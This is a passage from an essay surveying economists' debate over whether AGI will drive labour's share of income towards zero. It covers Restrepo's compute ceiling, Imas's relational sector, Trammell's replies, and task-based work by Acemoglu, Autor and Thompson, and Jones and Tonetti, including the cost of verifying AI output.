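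Raising the estimate of the brain's computing power from Korinek and Juelfs's 10¹⁵ operations a second to 10¹⁸ delays the 50% date by only about six years if compute triples yearly. The table is also based on all 8 billion people, including babies, working round the clock. If half of them worked a quarter of the time, each ceiling would arrive about two years sooner. Lichtenberg mistakenly gives 10¹⁸ as the combined power of all human brains, but in the paper it is the upper estimate for one brain. With Lichtenberg's figure, the ceiling on labour's share of income would already be 0.1%.

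These dates are not forecasts. The ceiling applies only once machines can do all the bottleneck work, including the physical part, which needs robots as well as chips. The calculation also assumes that software is as efficient as a brain. If it is less efficient, matching a person would take more compute and the ceiling would fall later.

Compute may not go on tripling either. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts its growth at 2.6 times over a year, which would move the 50% date to 2036. Money is a bigger obstacle. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and the large cloud companies have been raising theirs by about 70% a year. Nine more years of growth at that rate would multiply total spending by almost 120, to more than the world now produces. Compute could keep tripling until 2035 only if chips became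 cheaper much faster than they have so far, or if AI had already made the world economy far larger.

In *Discussion*, their published comments on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that Restrepo simply assumes compute will keep growing. They note that yearly gains in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. If the compute needed to match a worker kept costing more than the worker's wage, firms would have little reason to buy more, and compute could stop growing. Labour's share would then stop falling too. Thompson and colleagues cite research on computer vision by Svanberg and others, which estimates that even if the cost of automation halves every year, people will still be cheaper decades from now for some tasks that machines can already do.

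Another of their reasons for expecting a delay no longer holds. They noted that the best AI system scored 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, while the average person scored 62%. They thought that beating people at such tasks might take many orders of magnitude more compute. AI systems have since passed the human average.

Benzell and Fradkin both expect labour's share of income to last longer than the faster column suggests. Benzell gives a more than nine-in-ten chance that it will fall to between 5% and 20%, but a less than one-in-ten chance that it will be below 1% a century after AGI. Fradkin also thinks a share below 1% by then is unlikely.

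### A zone without AGI

Restrepo's most reassuring result is that total wages can never fall below their level before AGI. He imagines a representative group of workers moving to a zone without AGI and producing things the old way. In the example above, the twenty people would make 10 meals an hour in the zone, but the main economy would lose the 15 they had been adding. A competitive economy already arranges production so that no reshuffling can raise output, so the workers must add at least as much by staying as they could make in the zone. Their wages with AGI must therefore be at least as high as their old ones.

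The argument works because people in the zone need nothing that the machines need. Benzell explains this with the example of a whaler whose friend discovers an oil well. If oil is the only thing anybody consumes, the whaler still has as much as before, but if he sells his oil to buy other things, the oil from the well makes the price collapse and ruins him.

A shortage of land puts people in the second position. Suppose each meal made per hour also needs a field, and there are 1,000 fields and enough compute to make a million meals an hour. The economy can then make only 1,000 meals an hour. Adding compute or workers doesn't raise output, but adding a field raises it by one meal an hour, so the rent of a field rises to nearly that much. The twenty people in the zone need 10 fields to make their 10 meals, and they pay almost everything they make in rent.

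Restrepo accepts that the argument fails when both economies need the same scarce inputs, but he replies that AGI should also help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, wages and rents combined would still rise, because people own the land too. If the twenty people owned ten fields, they could keep their 10 meals, or rent out the fields and earn nearly as much without working. This would do little for people who own no land. Benzell thinks a very powerful AI economy might use up the wood before people could get to the forest. Fradkin calls the idea that everybody could walk away and rebuild the old economy "ridiculous".

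Even where the argument holds, it offers workers less protection than it seems to. Restrepo's "pre-AGI economy" has no compute at all, so his floor is what people would earn if computers did no work. Wages could fall a long way from today's level without reaching that floor. Thompson and colleagues similarly argue that moving from today's partial automation to full automation might not benefit workers. They cite research by Autor and Thompson finding that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also doubt that workers would keep receiving the full value of what they add if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power. The floor also applies only to total wages, so particular groups of workers could still lose badly.

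### Scarce compute or missing algorithms

How workers fare during the transition depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, a method for automating a task may exist for years before anyone can spare the compute to use it. Machines then take over the tasks in an occupation one at a time, beginning with those that need the least compute. Total wages rise throughout, but pay in the occupation falls for a while as people move to its remaining tasks, and then recovers. Machines take on the last task only when human pay has risen to the cost of the compute needed to do it, so pay does not drop suddenly.

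If compute is plentiful but the algorithm is missing, change comes in jumps. A translator might earn $60 an hour because no program can do the final part of the job, even though the compute for it would cost only $5. Once someone finds the algorithm, the translator's pay drops to $5, and there is no other task to move to. The lost $55 was a premium for doing work that no machine could do. Meanwhile, pay can jump for workers whose tasks machines still can't do, and total wages can rise or fall.

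According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the world's capacity to run AI models is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold, though Epoch AI considers these estimates highly uncertain. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic made subscribers use up their allowances faster at peak hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video generator Sora as use of its coding assistant surged. Restrepo anticipates this kind of rationing in his slides. A few very valuable uses, such as scientific research, could absorb so much compute that AI stays out of the rest of the economy for a while.

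Prices give a different signal. On the smooth path, each unit of compute steadily loses value as more accumulates, while on the jagged path its value can jump when a new algorithm makes it more useful. Epoch AI reports that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which fits the jagged path better, though a few months of prices are weak evidence. Lichtenberg also thinks the jagged path looks more like the present, and compares its winners to data centre builders, who earn about 32% more than other construction workers. But a building boom would raise their pay on either path.

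Thompson and colleagues expect compute to limit the automation of some tasks and algorithms to limit the automation of others. If so, two people in the same office could have very different experiences, depending on which limit applies to each person's job.

### Work that compute cannot match

Restrepo's results assume that machines can match every kind of human work at some finite cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that if firms run more and more AI agents without enough human oversight, part of the measured output is counterfeit and erodes the economy's real capital. Growth would then depend on how much work people can verify. Restrepo could answer that checking is another kind of work that machines will learn to do. The objection is serious only if people cannot safely hand over the checking to machines, however much compute is available.

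Thompson and colleagues give sport as a harder case. They find it difficult to imagine compute replacing athletes, because the human struggle is a large part of what spectators pay for. The theory could still hold, because they show that growth could continue without limit even if machines could do only some tasks, provided those tasks were enough to keep output growing. Athletes would keep their jobs, but if their work was supplementary, their pay would eventually stop rising and labour's share would still head towards zero.

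The theory fails if work of this kind is a bottleneck, meaning that no machine could do it and its price would keep rising as people grew richer. The wages of those who did it could then keep up with the economy. Restrepo finds it hard to think of anything valued for cultural reasons that would qualify. Human performers have to compete with AI-generated entertainment, and what people admire varies from place to place. He writes in the slides that the American football star Tom Brady "would be a poor Colombian". He thinks that even if everybody came to value some form of art without limit, it would support growing wages for only a few people.

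Benzell gives the example of *pidyon haben*, a Jewish ceremony in which the father of a firstborn son pays five silver pieces to a *kohen*, a member of the priestly family. Benzell thinks a machine cannot take the payment, because a human rabbi decides whether the ceremony counts. Fradkin, however, can easily imagine a virtual *kohen*. Even if Benzell is right, the payments would become a vanishing share of a growing economy unless the fee or the number of firstborn sons grew with it.

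Thompson and colleagues object more broadly to how Restrepo treats spending. His formula combines what the economy can make with what people want, and it assumes that doubling every input doubles the benefit. At unchanged prices, a society ten times richer would then buy ten times as much of everything. In practice, people shift their spending towards services such as health care, education and entertainment as their incomes rise. If they keep wanting more services provided by people as they get richer, human work could still be a bottleneck for growth.

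## The view that people will keep paying for people

Alex Imas thinks people will keep buying more from each other as they get richer, even if machines could do the same work. In *What will be scarce?*, he supposes that machines can cheaply make almost everything people make now. People would then have money left over, and he expects them to spend much of it on things they value partly because a person provides them. He calls this part of the economy the relational sector, which includes artists, tailors, nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers and clergy.

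His opening example is Starbucks. Machines that make coffee have existed for years, and the company tried using more of them and fewer staff. It later decided this was a mistake and started hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded more customers to stay. The Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans* (2026) gives a more everyday example. The columnist bought something wooden from a local carpenter who could re-sand it later if necessary. Neither example isolates the value of the person, because a good seat doesn't require a barista and a repair service is useful whoever provides it.

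### From farms to services

Imas's main argument is the historical one he used against Ricardo, that when machines make some goods cheap, spending and jobs move elsewhere. Economists call this structural change, and farming is the standard example. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, and less than 2% are today. Farming produces more than it used to, but Americans can only eat so much, so it is now a much smaller part of the economy.

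Two forces can cause such a shift. One is the cost disease, which economists associate with William Baumol. Suppose a shirt and a haircut each take an hour of work, and then machines cut the time for a shirt to six minutes. A haircut now costs as much as ten shirts. If people keep buying one haircut for every shirt, haircuts rise from half of their spending to ten-elevenths, even though barbers have not improved.

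The other force is rising income. Richer people spend a smaller share of their money on food and a larger share on restaurants, even if prices stay the same. Economists measure this with income elasticity, which is how strongly spending on something rises with income. If it is above 1, that thing takes up a growing share of the budget as people get richer. Imas gives rising income more weight than the cost disease, because higher incomes would push spending towards the relational sector even if machines raised productivity equally everywhere.

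Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, used data from 39 countries since the Second World War to estimate how demand responds to income and to prices. They then calculated how much of the movement of workers between sectors within countries each could explain. Income accounted for 98% of the shift between agriculture and manufacturing and at least 73% of the shift between manufacturing and services. Imas gives the overall figure as over 75%.

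These are shares of what their model predicts, and the model fits farming much better than services. An earlier study of the United States by Timo Boppart found that income and prices mattered about equally. The effect of income also looks small in rich countries. Comin and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 1.04 for services in the Netherlands in 2000. At that rate, if a country became ten times richer and prices stayed the same, the share of its spending on services would rise by only about a tenth, for example from 60% to 66%.

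A bigger problem is that some services, such as phone contracts, aren't things people want from a person. And until now only people could give haircuts or nursing care, so we can't tell from rising spending on them whether customers cared that a person provided them. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell says such jobs have lasted mainly because human minds and hands could do things nothing else could, an advantage that AI would remove.

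Imas's evidence about the rich has the same problem, because it comes from households choosing among things that mostly required human work anyway. In 2022 the top fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, and the gap was wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

### T-shirts and art prints

Imas therefore needs separate evidence that people want humans involved in what they pay for. He starts from the literary critic René Girard's idea that we want things partly because others want them and can't have them. This desire is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison, so Imas expects people to spend a larger share of their money on it as they get richer.

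*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) tested whether people would pay more for something that others were barred from buying. The 118 participants, in a university laboratory, had each earned $15 and could use it to buy a T-shirt designed for the experiment. They wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter drew a price at random. Anybody who had bid more than the price got the shirt at that price, so they gained nothing by bidding too high or too low. In some sessions the experimenter first rolled a die to bar some people from buying: one in a group of four, two in a group of six or three in a group of eight. The median bid among the rest was $5, compared with $2.50 in sessions where everybody could buy.

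Imas summarises the result as "roughly doubled", which is at the high end of what the experiments found. The average bid rose by nearly 50%. In an anonymous online version with 100 people and an art print, the median bid rose from $4 to $6 when participants knew that 40 of them would be unable to buy. Another online experiment supports his explanation better. People raised their bids when they knew that those who might miss out wanted the print at least as much as they did, but not when the others wanted it less. About half of the participants behaved this way, and a fifth did the opposite.

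This has little to do with human work. Nobody needed to sew the T-shirt by hand for the effect to appear, and a company with a fully automated factory could also limit its supply. Imas and Madarász themselves mention the streetwear brand Supreme, which sells fairly ordinary clothes in small quantities at large markups.

Imas tries to fill this gap with newer work he did with Graelin Mandel. They asked people to bid for art prints, varying both the part AI had played in making the print and the number of copies. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to the value of an AI-made one. Imas thinks this is because an AI image seems endlessly reproducible even when only one copy exists. He told Patel that for AI prints it made no difference whether there was one copy or 500, which doesn't match the 21% in his essay.

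How people choose art prints is a poor guide to how they would choose nurses or teachers. Patients don't value a nurse for being unavailable to other patients. Parents who hire a private tutor may want an advantage over other children, but a machine that taught better would provide that advantage. Choosing a human nurse over a more reliable machine could also harm a patient's health, whereas choosing a human-made print costs the buyer only a few dollars.

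The print experiment may also understate how much people value having a human nurse. Imas thinks people value empathy and connection for their own sake, which the experiment doesn't measure. This seems likely to matter more in care than in art, because the nurse is in the room with the patient. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data they need, and suggested asking people what they would pay for a fully automated service and for the same service with one task left to a person.

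### Does it matter who made it?

The most direct test so far went against Imas. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, ran a market in simple computer games with 1,025 participants. Some participants designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, and an AI working alone made others. Buyers, using real money, said how much they would pay to play the new game for at least a minute instead of the plain one it was based on.

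In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the people's. Professional designers and other creative workers did somewhat better than amateurs but still worse than the AI. Across the studies, buyers who didn't know who had designed a game offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's, and buyers who did know offered 6.0 cents more. The 0.8-cent difference is well within chance. Buyers had paid attention to the information, since they later remembered correctly who had designed 93% of the games. Telling them that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

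A defender of Imas could fairly reply that this was hardly a human product, since AI wrote the code for every game and the buyer never met the designer. But if buyers need to meet the person, the relational sector is smaller, because it excludes a lot of design, writing and illustration.

People say they prefer human work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many studies of this and reports that people like the same painting less, and think it is worth less, when they are told that AI made it. Researchers usually explain this by the effort behind a work, the connection to its maker, or the value of having a mind behind it. However, people may not always act on this preference. Stuff (2025) describes an experiment in which readers spent no less time on a story with an AI label, though almost 40% said afterwards that they would have paid less for it.

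In research by Horton, as described by Columbia Business School, people valued art labeled as human-made more highly when they saw it in comparison with AI art, but not when nobody mentioned AI. If that is right, the premium for human work could grow as AI art spreads, because buyers would always have the comparison in mind.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues in *AI and the Human Condition* that cheap, good AI art will make human art more desirable because a human made it. He thinks that his verbal tics and factual slips are part of what his listeners want. He also argues that podcasts help create community, because thousands of people hear the same episode and can talk about it, whereas a chatbot gives each user a different answer. He admits that he has an interest in all this being true.

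The community argument is better, but it depends on how people use AI today. A company could show the same AI-made film to millions of people. Even if audiences insist on human hosts, one podcast can serve an enormous audience, so this demand may support very few jobs. Trammell allows that a few top entertainers could keep labour's share of income up while everyone else's wages shrink towards nothing as a share of the economy.

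### How fast people get tired of machine goods

Trammell shows that even a weak preference for goods and services provided by people could keep labour's share of income high, because the number of workers can't exceed the population, while machine-made goods can multiply without limit. Whether it does depends on how quickly the value of an extra machine-made good falls as such goods become plentiful.

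Suppose that people spend 60 on machine goods and 40 on human services, and that machine goods no longer need any human work. The quantity of machine goods then grows 100-fold, while the quantity and price of human services stay the same. If the value of one more machine good falls with the power p of the quantity, spending on machine goods becomes

60 × 100 × 100⁻ᵖ

because there are 100 times as many of them and each sells for 100⁻ᵖ of its old price.

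| Power p | Fall in value with each doubling | Spending on machine goods | Spending on human services | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 600 | 40 | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 65% | 6 | 40 | 87% |

If the value of each machine good falls by more than half every time the quantity doubles, machine goods become so cheap that total spending on them shrinks, and nearly all income ends up going to people for their work. If the value falls by less than half, nearly all income goes to the owners of machines. In every row of the table, people have 100 times as many machine goods.

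Trammell's own example is a person whose satisfaction is

10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)

where K is machine goods and L is human services. Machine goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so this person could live very well without ever dealing with another worker. Yet labour's share still rises towards 100% as K grows, because K eventually has almost nothing left to add. Human services are also a luxury here. If there are five units of machine goods and one unit of human services per person, somebody with less than 38% of the average budget buys no human services at all.

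Economic models usually leave out the possibility that people will keep paying for work done by people, because they represent everything an economy makes as one good called output. In such a model, robots that can build more robots without human help can also perform concerts. Trammell nevertheless thinks the models are probably right about where labour's share of income is heading.

### The Mongolian economist

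His main reason is that the goods machines make keep changing. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who notices that people will eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, but that a song will always need a singer. The economist concludes that Mongolians will one day spend nearly all their income on songs. A thousand years later, Mongolians spend almost none of their income on songs, because other people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. In the United States today, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of national output.

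A steady supply of new products keeps the economy out of the table's bottom row. People may tire quickly of any one product without tiring of machine goods in general. Trammell compares this to Coca-Cola, whose original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today as rivals kept inventing other drinks. Its share fell even though its maker could restrict supply, which workers as a whole can't do.

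People can invent new human services as well. Ben Thompson points out that podcasts didn't exist thirty years ago. Trammell accepts this but thinks machines have the advantage, because new human services are limited to what humans can do, while very capable machines could make a practically unlimited range of things.

Imas replies that singers are the wrong example. The services he counts as relational, which include education, care and hospitality, already employ nearly 50 million Americans. He also thinks the decline of craftsmen is weak evidence about the future, because most households were too poor to turn down a cheap factory shirt. People may start to care who made their shirts once everybody can afford them.

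Trammell replied beneath the essay that rich people have always spent more on human services than poor people have, yet we still spend almost nothing on human performers, even though we are hundreds of times richer than people were in the Dark Ages. How billionaires live today is therefore a poor guide to how everyone will live once they are as rich. Someone who looked at a medieval lord with a house full of servants to predict how an ordinary American spends $40,000 now would have been badly wrong.

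Trammell is persuasive about the method. Work for joiners, minstrels and footmen declined as incomes rose. But the Mongolian comparison leaves out teachers and nurses, whose work has grown enormously, and nobody yet knows how much of that growth would have happened if machines could have done the work. His argument would be much weaker if parents insisted on human teachers.

People's limited time is another obstacle. A concert takes an evening, so if machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people might skip the concert even if the tickets are free. Trammell expects the same with taxis, since passengers who prefer a driverless car wouldn't take one with a driver at any price. One reader objected that some services are pointless without a person, and that a tantra workshop led by a robot isn't a tantra workshop. Machines might also do most of the work and leave people a small part,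 but Trammell doubts that anybody would pay much for a machine-made sweater with a single human stitch.

Human services may also have to compete with other things that stay scarce, such as natural beaches. Some spending has no natural limit because it is competitive. Two countries in an arms race, for example, may each want more machines however many they already have.

### Machines that buy from machines

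Patel raises a different objection, that money will flow out of the human economy and not come back. People will spend some of their income on each other and some on machine goods, but the machine economy's earnings will go to more factories and research, never to human services such as a barista's. The human economy should therefore become an ever smaller share of the whole.

Most of the income in an economy full of machines trading with each other could still be spent on ballet, because the machines' share of the economy depends on their price as well as their number. Trammell told Patel that each robot might build a hundred more in a year while the number of ballerinas stayed the same. But if the price of a robot fell by more than 99%, all the robots together would be worth less than before.

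The objection works if the owners of the machines never want to stop building. Patel's example is Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, where it pays for data centres. A few owners like that could come to dominate the economy, because they reinvest while others spend. Imas agrees that his argument fails for people who want to accumulate wealth for its own sake. But he thinks most rich people want admiration, and that in the past they eventually stopped accumulating wealth when they gave their money away, built libraries or died. Trammell notes that they can also win admiration by owning rocket companies, which may not always need to employ people. The pressure to spend would be even weaker if people lived much longer or if AI systems came to own property. Imas sees no reason why an AI acting for itself would prefer to deal with humans.

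### Could machines supply the warmth?

All of this assumes that people will keep preferring people to machines. Restrepo's example of an imaginary AI therapist suggests that they might not. People may prefer a human therapist today only because they are unfamiliar with the alternative, and children who grow up confiding in machines may not share that preference.

Imas told Patel that evolution might preserve the preference, because people who like dealing with other people are more likely to find partners and have children than people who are content with a machine. Patel answered that this depends on how people reproduce in future. Even if Imas is right, evolution takes many generations, and people could change their habits in one. Imas called it an open question. His view requires that replacing a person, unlike replacing a horse, makes the product itself worth less to the buyer. He said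 his argument fails if that isn't true of enough jobs.

### What Imas claims about the labour share

Imas says that labour's share of income may well fall as automation advances, and that a lot of income may also go to land, energy and computing capacity. But he argues that spending and jobs will move towards the relational sector, and that this will keep labour's share well above zero. Trammell thinks it will probably approach zero in the very long run, though he agrees that the taste for human services should slow the fall. Both views could fit the evidence for several decades.

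A large relational sector would not guarantee good pay. If millions of people lost office jobs and trained as carers, carers' wages could fall, as weavers' wages did when too many people took up weaving. Customers would also need money. A reader of Imas's essay objected that Imas assumes most people will share in the gains from AI, which the reader thought more likely in Europe than in the United States. Owners of machines might hire many tutors and cooks, but if everyone else had little to spend, those jobs would depend on the tastes of a few people.

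Imas limits his argument to rich countries, where growing incomes could pay for the change. He is more worried about countries that export cheap goods. Machines in rich countries could take over that production, and the exporters would lose their customers before their own people were rich enough to pay for much of each other's time.

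## The view that work will change rather than disappear

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that the United States is short of radiologists and that some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month. Hinton was roughly right about the technology, because American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging. But a radiologist also compares the scan with the patient's history, decides how urgent the case is, explains the result and signs the report.

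An ageing population explains part of the shortage of radiologists, so the shortage doesn't show clearly how AI affects demand for workers. Many economists nevertheless expect most jobs to change in the same way, with machines taking over some tasks while people do the rest and find new ones. Their argument is about whether people will still be profitable to employ and, unlike Imas's, doesn't depend on customers caring who does the work.

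### Old tasks and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) sets out the standard version of this view. Pascual Restrepo co-wrote it six years before he wrote *We Won't be Missed*. The paper describes two opposing forces. The first is displacement, in which machines take over a task from people, as when a car factory buys welding robots. This always lowers labour's share of what the factory produces, and it can lower the demand for workers even though the factory has become more productive. The second is reinstatement, in which workers gain a task that did not exist before, such as programming the robots. This always raises both labour's share and the demand for workers.

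Suppose people do 100 kinds of task. Each year machines take over 5% of them and five new ones appear, so the number stays at 100. If machines can do half of the new tasks as soon as they appear, the number falls towards 50. If machines can do all the new tasks, it falls towards zero.

Even before today's AI existed, machines had begun to displace American workers faster, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks did less to make up for the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo find this pattern over the three decades before their paper. They infer it from industry data because nobody counts tasks.

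The record looks better over a longer period. As mentioned earlier, 63.5% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, according to research by the MIT economist David Autor and colleagues. A new title doesn't always mean new work, but MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* describes later research by Autor's group showing that new work also pays better, because few people have the expertise to do it. Governments can help create such work. Building war plants in the 1940s seems to have moved local workers into better-paid jobs that required more expertise.

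All this happened slowly. If the change was steady, the share of Americans working under the old titles shrank by only about 1.3% a year. New work also pays extra because people take time to learn it. If software learned it first, there would be no extra pay and possibly no job. Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory can't rule this out, because it defines new tasks as ones in which people have a comparative advantage. It shows that such tasks help workers, but not that new ones will keep appearing.

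### Which part of the job goes

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that when machines take over some of a job's tasks, the effect on pay depends on which tasks they take. If machines take the easy tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If machines take the hard tasks, more people can do what remains, so pay falls and employment can grow.

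Expertise raises pay because it is scarce. Crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but almost anybody can learn to be a crossing guard. *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024) gives median annual earnings of $36,370 for crossing guards and $137,380 for air traffic controllers.

Bookkeepers and inventory clerks, who track stock in warehouses and shops, were both highly exposed to computers, so most forecasts would have treated them alike. Computers took over the simpler parts of bookkeeping, and bookkeepers became fewer and better paid. But computers took over the most expert parts of the inventory clerk's job, and MIT Sloan reports that the number of clerks more than doubled while their real wages fell by 13%. Proofreading changed in a similar way to bookkeeping. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), proofreaders now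 work more like copy editors, helping writers with structure as well as spelling, and the job pays more because fewer people can do it.

This is a useful correction to lists of jobs "at risk", which are usually based on how many tasks a machine can do, regardless of which ones. It is only partly reassuring. If AI fills out a doctor's insurance forms, the doctor's expertise becomes more valuable. If AI makes the diagnosis and leaves the doctor to comfort the patient, many more people could do the job, and it would probably pay less.

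The theory also assumes that some tasks will not be automated. In Wladawsky-Berger's summary, these are the generic tasks that need only abilities everyone has, such as common sense. The assumption was reasonable for the computers that replaced ledgers, but AGI would have common sense too. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) does not treat the assumption as permanent, and considers scenarios that range from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labour.

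### The tenth hour

Suppose a surveyor takes ten hours to produce a report, and a machine can now do nine hours of that work instantly and for free. The surveyor can then produce ten reports in the time one used to take. Output per surveyor cannot rise more than tenfold while the remaining hour of work still needs a person, however good the machine becomes at the rest. That hour is a bottleneck in the ordinary sense, which differs from Restrepo's use of the term.

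The bottleneck means a person must still do the tenth hour of work, but it doesn't guarantee that all the surveyors keep their jobs. A firm with 100 surveyors would need only 30 if cheaper reports led customers to order three times as many, but 150 if they ordered fifteen times as many.

The last hour also becomes the most attractive one to automate. Once machines do the other nine, a machine that could do that hour would save the firm its whole wage bill, compared with a tenth of it at the start.

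### Weak links across the economy

The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. "Computers can invert matrices at lightning speed", writes Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He calls such steps weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much they hold back output. If machines could do some set of tasks in unlimited quantities, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

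(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of national income that now pays for those tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which means that tasks are poor replacements for one another. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited free office work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth.

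These numbers are surprisingly small and depend heavily on σ. Unlimited office work would raise output by half if σ is 0.5, and would more than triple it if σ is 0.75. Jones and Tonetti support their low figure with the history of computers. A chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000. Computing became so plentiful that its price fell faster than its use grew.

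The calculation also leaves the rest of the economy unchanged, as if the replaced office workers all stopped working. If they instead took the remaining human jobs, and were as good at them as the people already there, the same model gives a very different result. This table assumes that office workers are half the workforce and that the amount of other machinery stays fixed.

| | Total output | Pay in the remaining jobs |
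|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 100 |
| Replaced workers stay at home | 119 | 178 |
| Replaced workers take the remaining jobs | 148 | 37 |

Workers who are weak links earn very high pay as long as others can't move into the same work. If others can, output rises further but pay falls by more than 60%, at least until firms invest in more equipment. Optimism about wages therefore depends on both weak links and scarce expertise.

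Jones and Tonetti find that labour's share of income in the long run depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If machines can never do 3% of tasks but keep improving at the rest, labour's share eventually rises towards 100%, because human work is the only thing still scarce. Their examples of such work include running a kindergarten class and sitting with a dementia patient through a confused night. If machines can eventually do every task, labour's share falls to zero and economic growth explodes. Average incomes in the two cases are indistinguishable for about 75 years if machines improve at their historical pace.

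At that pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above their old trend. If machines everywhere improved as fast as computers have, growth would pass 6% a year by 2030, and income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. A model is no longer reliable when it predicts infinite income, but the difference between the two cases shows how much future income depends on how fast machines improve.

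That pace is difficult to measure. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each task had become over the decades. Their method implies that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

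*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) raises a more basic objection. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task by the same proportion, but in practice companies would aim their research at whichever tasks were limiting output. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, whose numbers, unlike those of human workers, could grow with investment. Both changes would make weak links disappear sooner, but Coey has not built the alternative model, so it is hard to say how much sooner.

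### Who checks the work

Checking is one weak link that AI makes worse. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, which warned that unchecked AI output could be counterfeit, compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Automation gets cheaper as computing does, but verification depends on human time and experience, so its cost falls much more slowly, if at all. The paper uses this difference to explain why AI first became popular for chat, pictures and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

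If an AI agent writes a contract in a minute and a lawyer needs an hour to check it, then in an eight-hour day the agent can write 480 contracts and the lawyer can check eight. The firm can hire more lawyers to check the other 472, hold them back or send them out unchecked.

Only the first choice creates jobs. The paper predicts that many firms will take the third, because the firms keep the savings while others bear much of the harm. Demand for human checkers would then depend on courts and regulators making firms pay for their mistakes. Even with such rules, one experienced person or an insurer could take responsibility for much of the machine work.

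The supply of people who can check AI's work could also run out. Junior lawyers learn to spot a bad contract by drafting hundreds of ordinary ones, and if AI drafts those, fewer people will become experts. Existing experts also help train AI to replace them whenever they record their judgements for it to learn from. Scarcity would raise the remaining experts' pay for a while, but this would do little for people who never got junior jobs.

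One reply is that AI can do the checking. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one contract in 100, and a second system misses one mistake in ten. Only one contract in 1,000 would then go out with a mistake. But if the second system learned from similar data and has the same blind spots, it might miss eight mistakes in ten, and eight contracts in 1,000 would go out wrong. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* is right that this kind of checking can create false confidence. But a tired lawyer misses mistakes too. To replace the lawyer, the system only has to be about as reliable, and developers can reduce shared blind spots by using different systems or methods. Verification looks like a serious bottleneck for now, but the paper doesn't give a strong reason to think that humans will always have to do it.

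### Slow organisations

Even if machines could do every task, firms would not replace all their workers immediately. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations change. They complain that most people take either the technology or the obstacles to change seriously, but rarely both. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues start from this obstacle and ask how regulators could make trials faster.

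Two of the three had already argued for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say the use of AI lags decades behind its invention in fields where mistakes can kill people. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that performed much worse in hospitals than in its developer's tests.

Acemoglu also thinks adoption will be slow. He expects AI to be able to replace less than 5% of work completely within ten years, according to Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), a Chinese translation of an essay he published that July. He points to the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which reached 95% accuracy in 1997. Consumers benefited little from the technology for the next two decades because of company takeovers, poor marketing choices and incompatible software.

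His forecasts are at the low end even among economists. According to Jones and Tonetti, in 2024 he expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated 0.7 points. Chicago Booth Review cites research finding that people have taken up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. But starting to use a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital, so rapid take-up doesn't show how soon AI will replace whole jobs.

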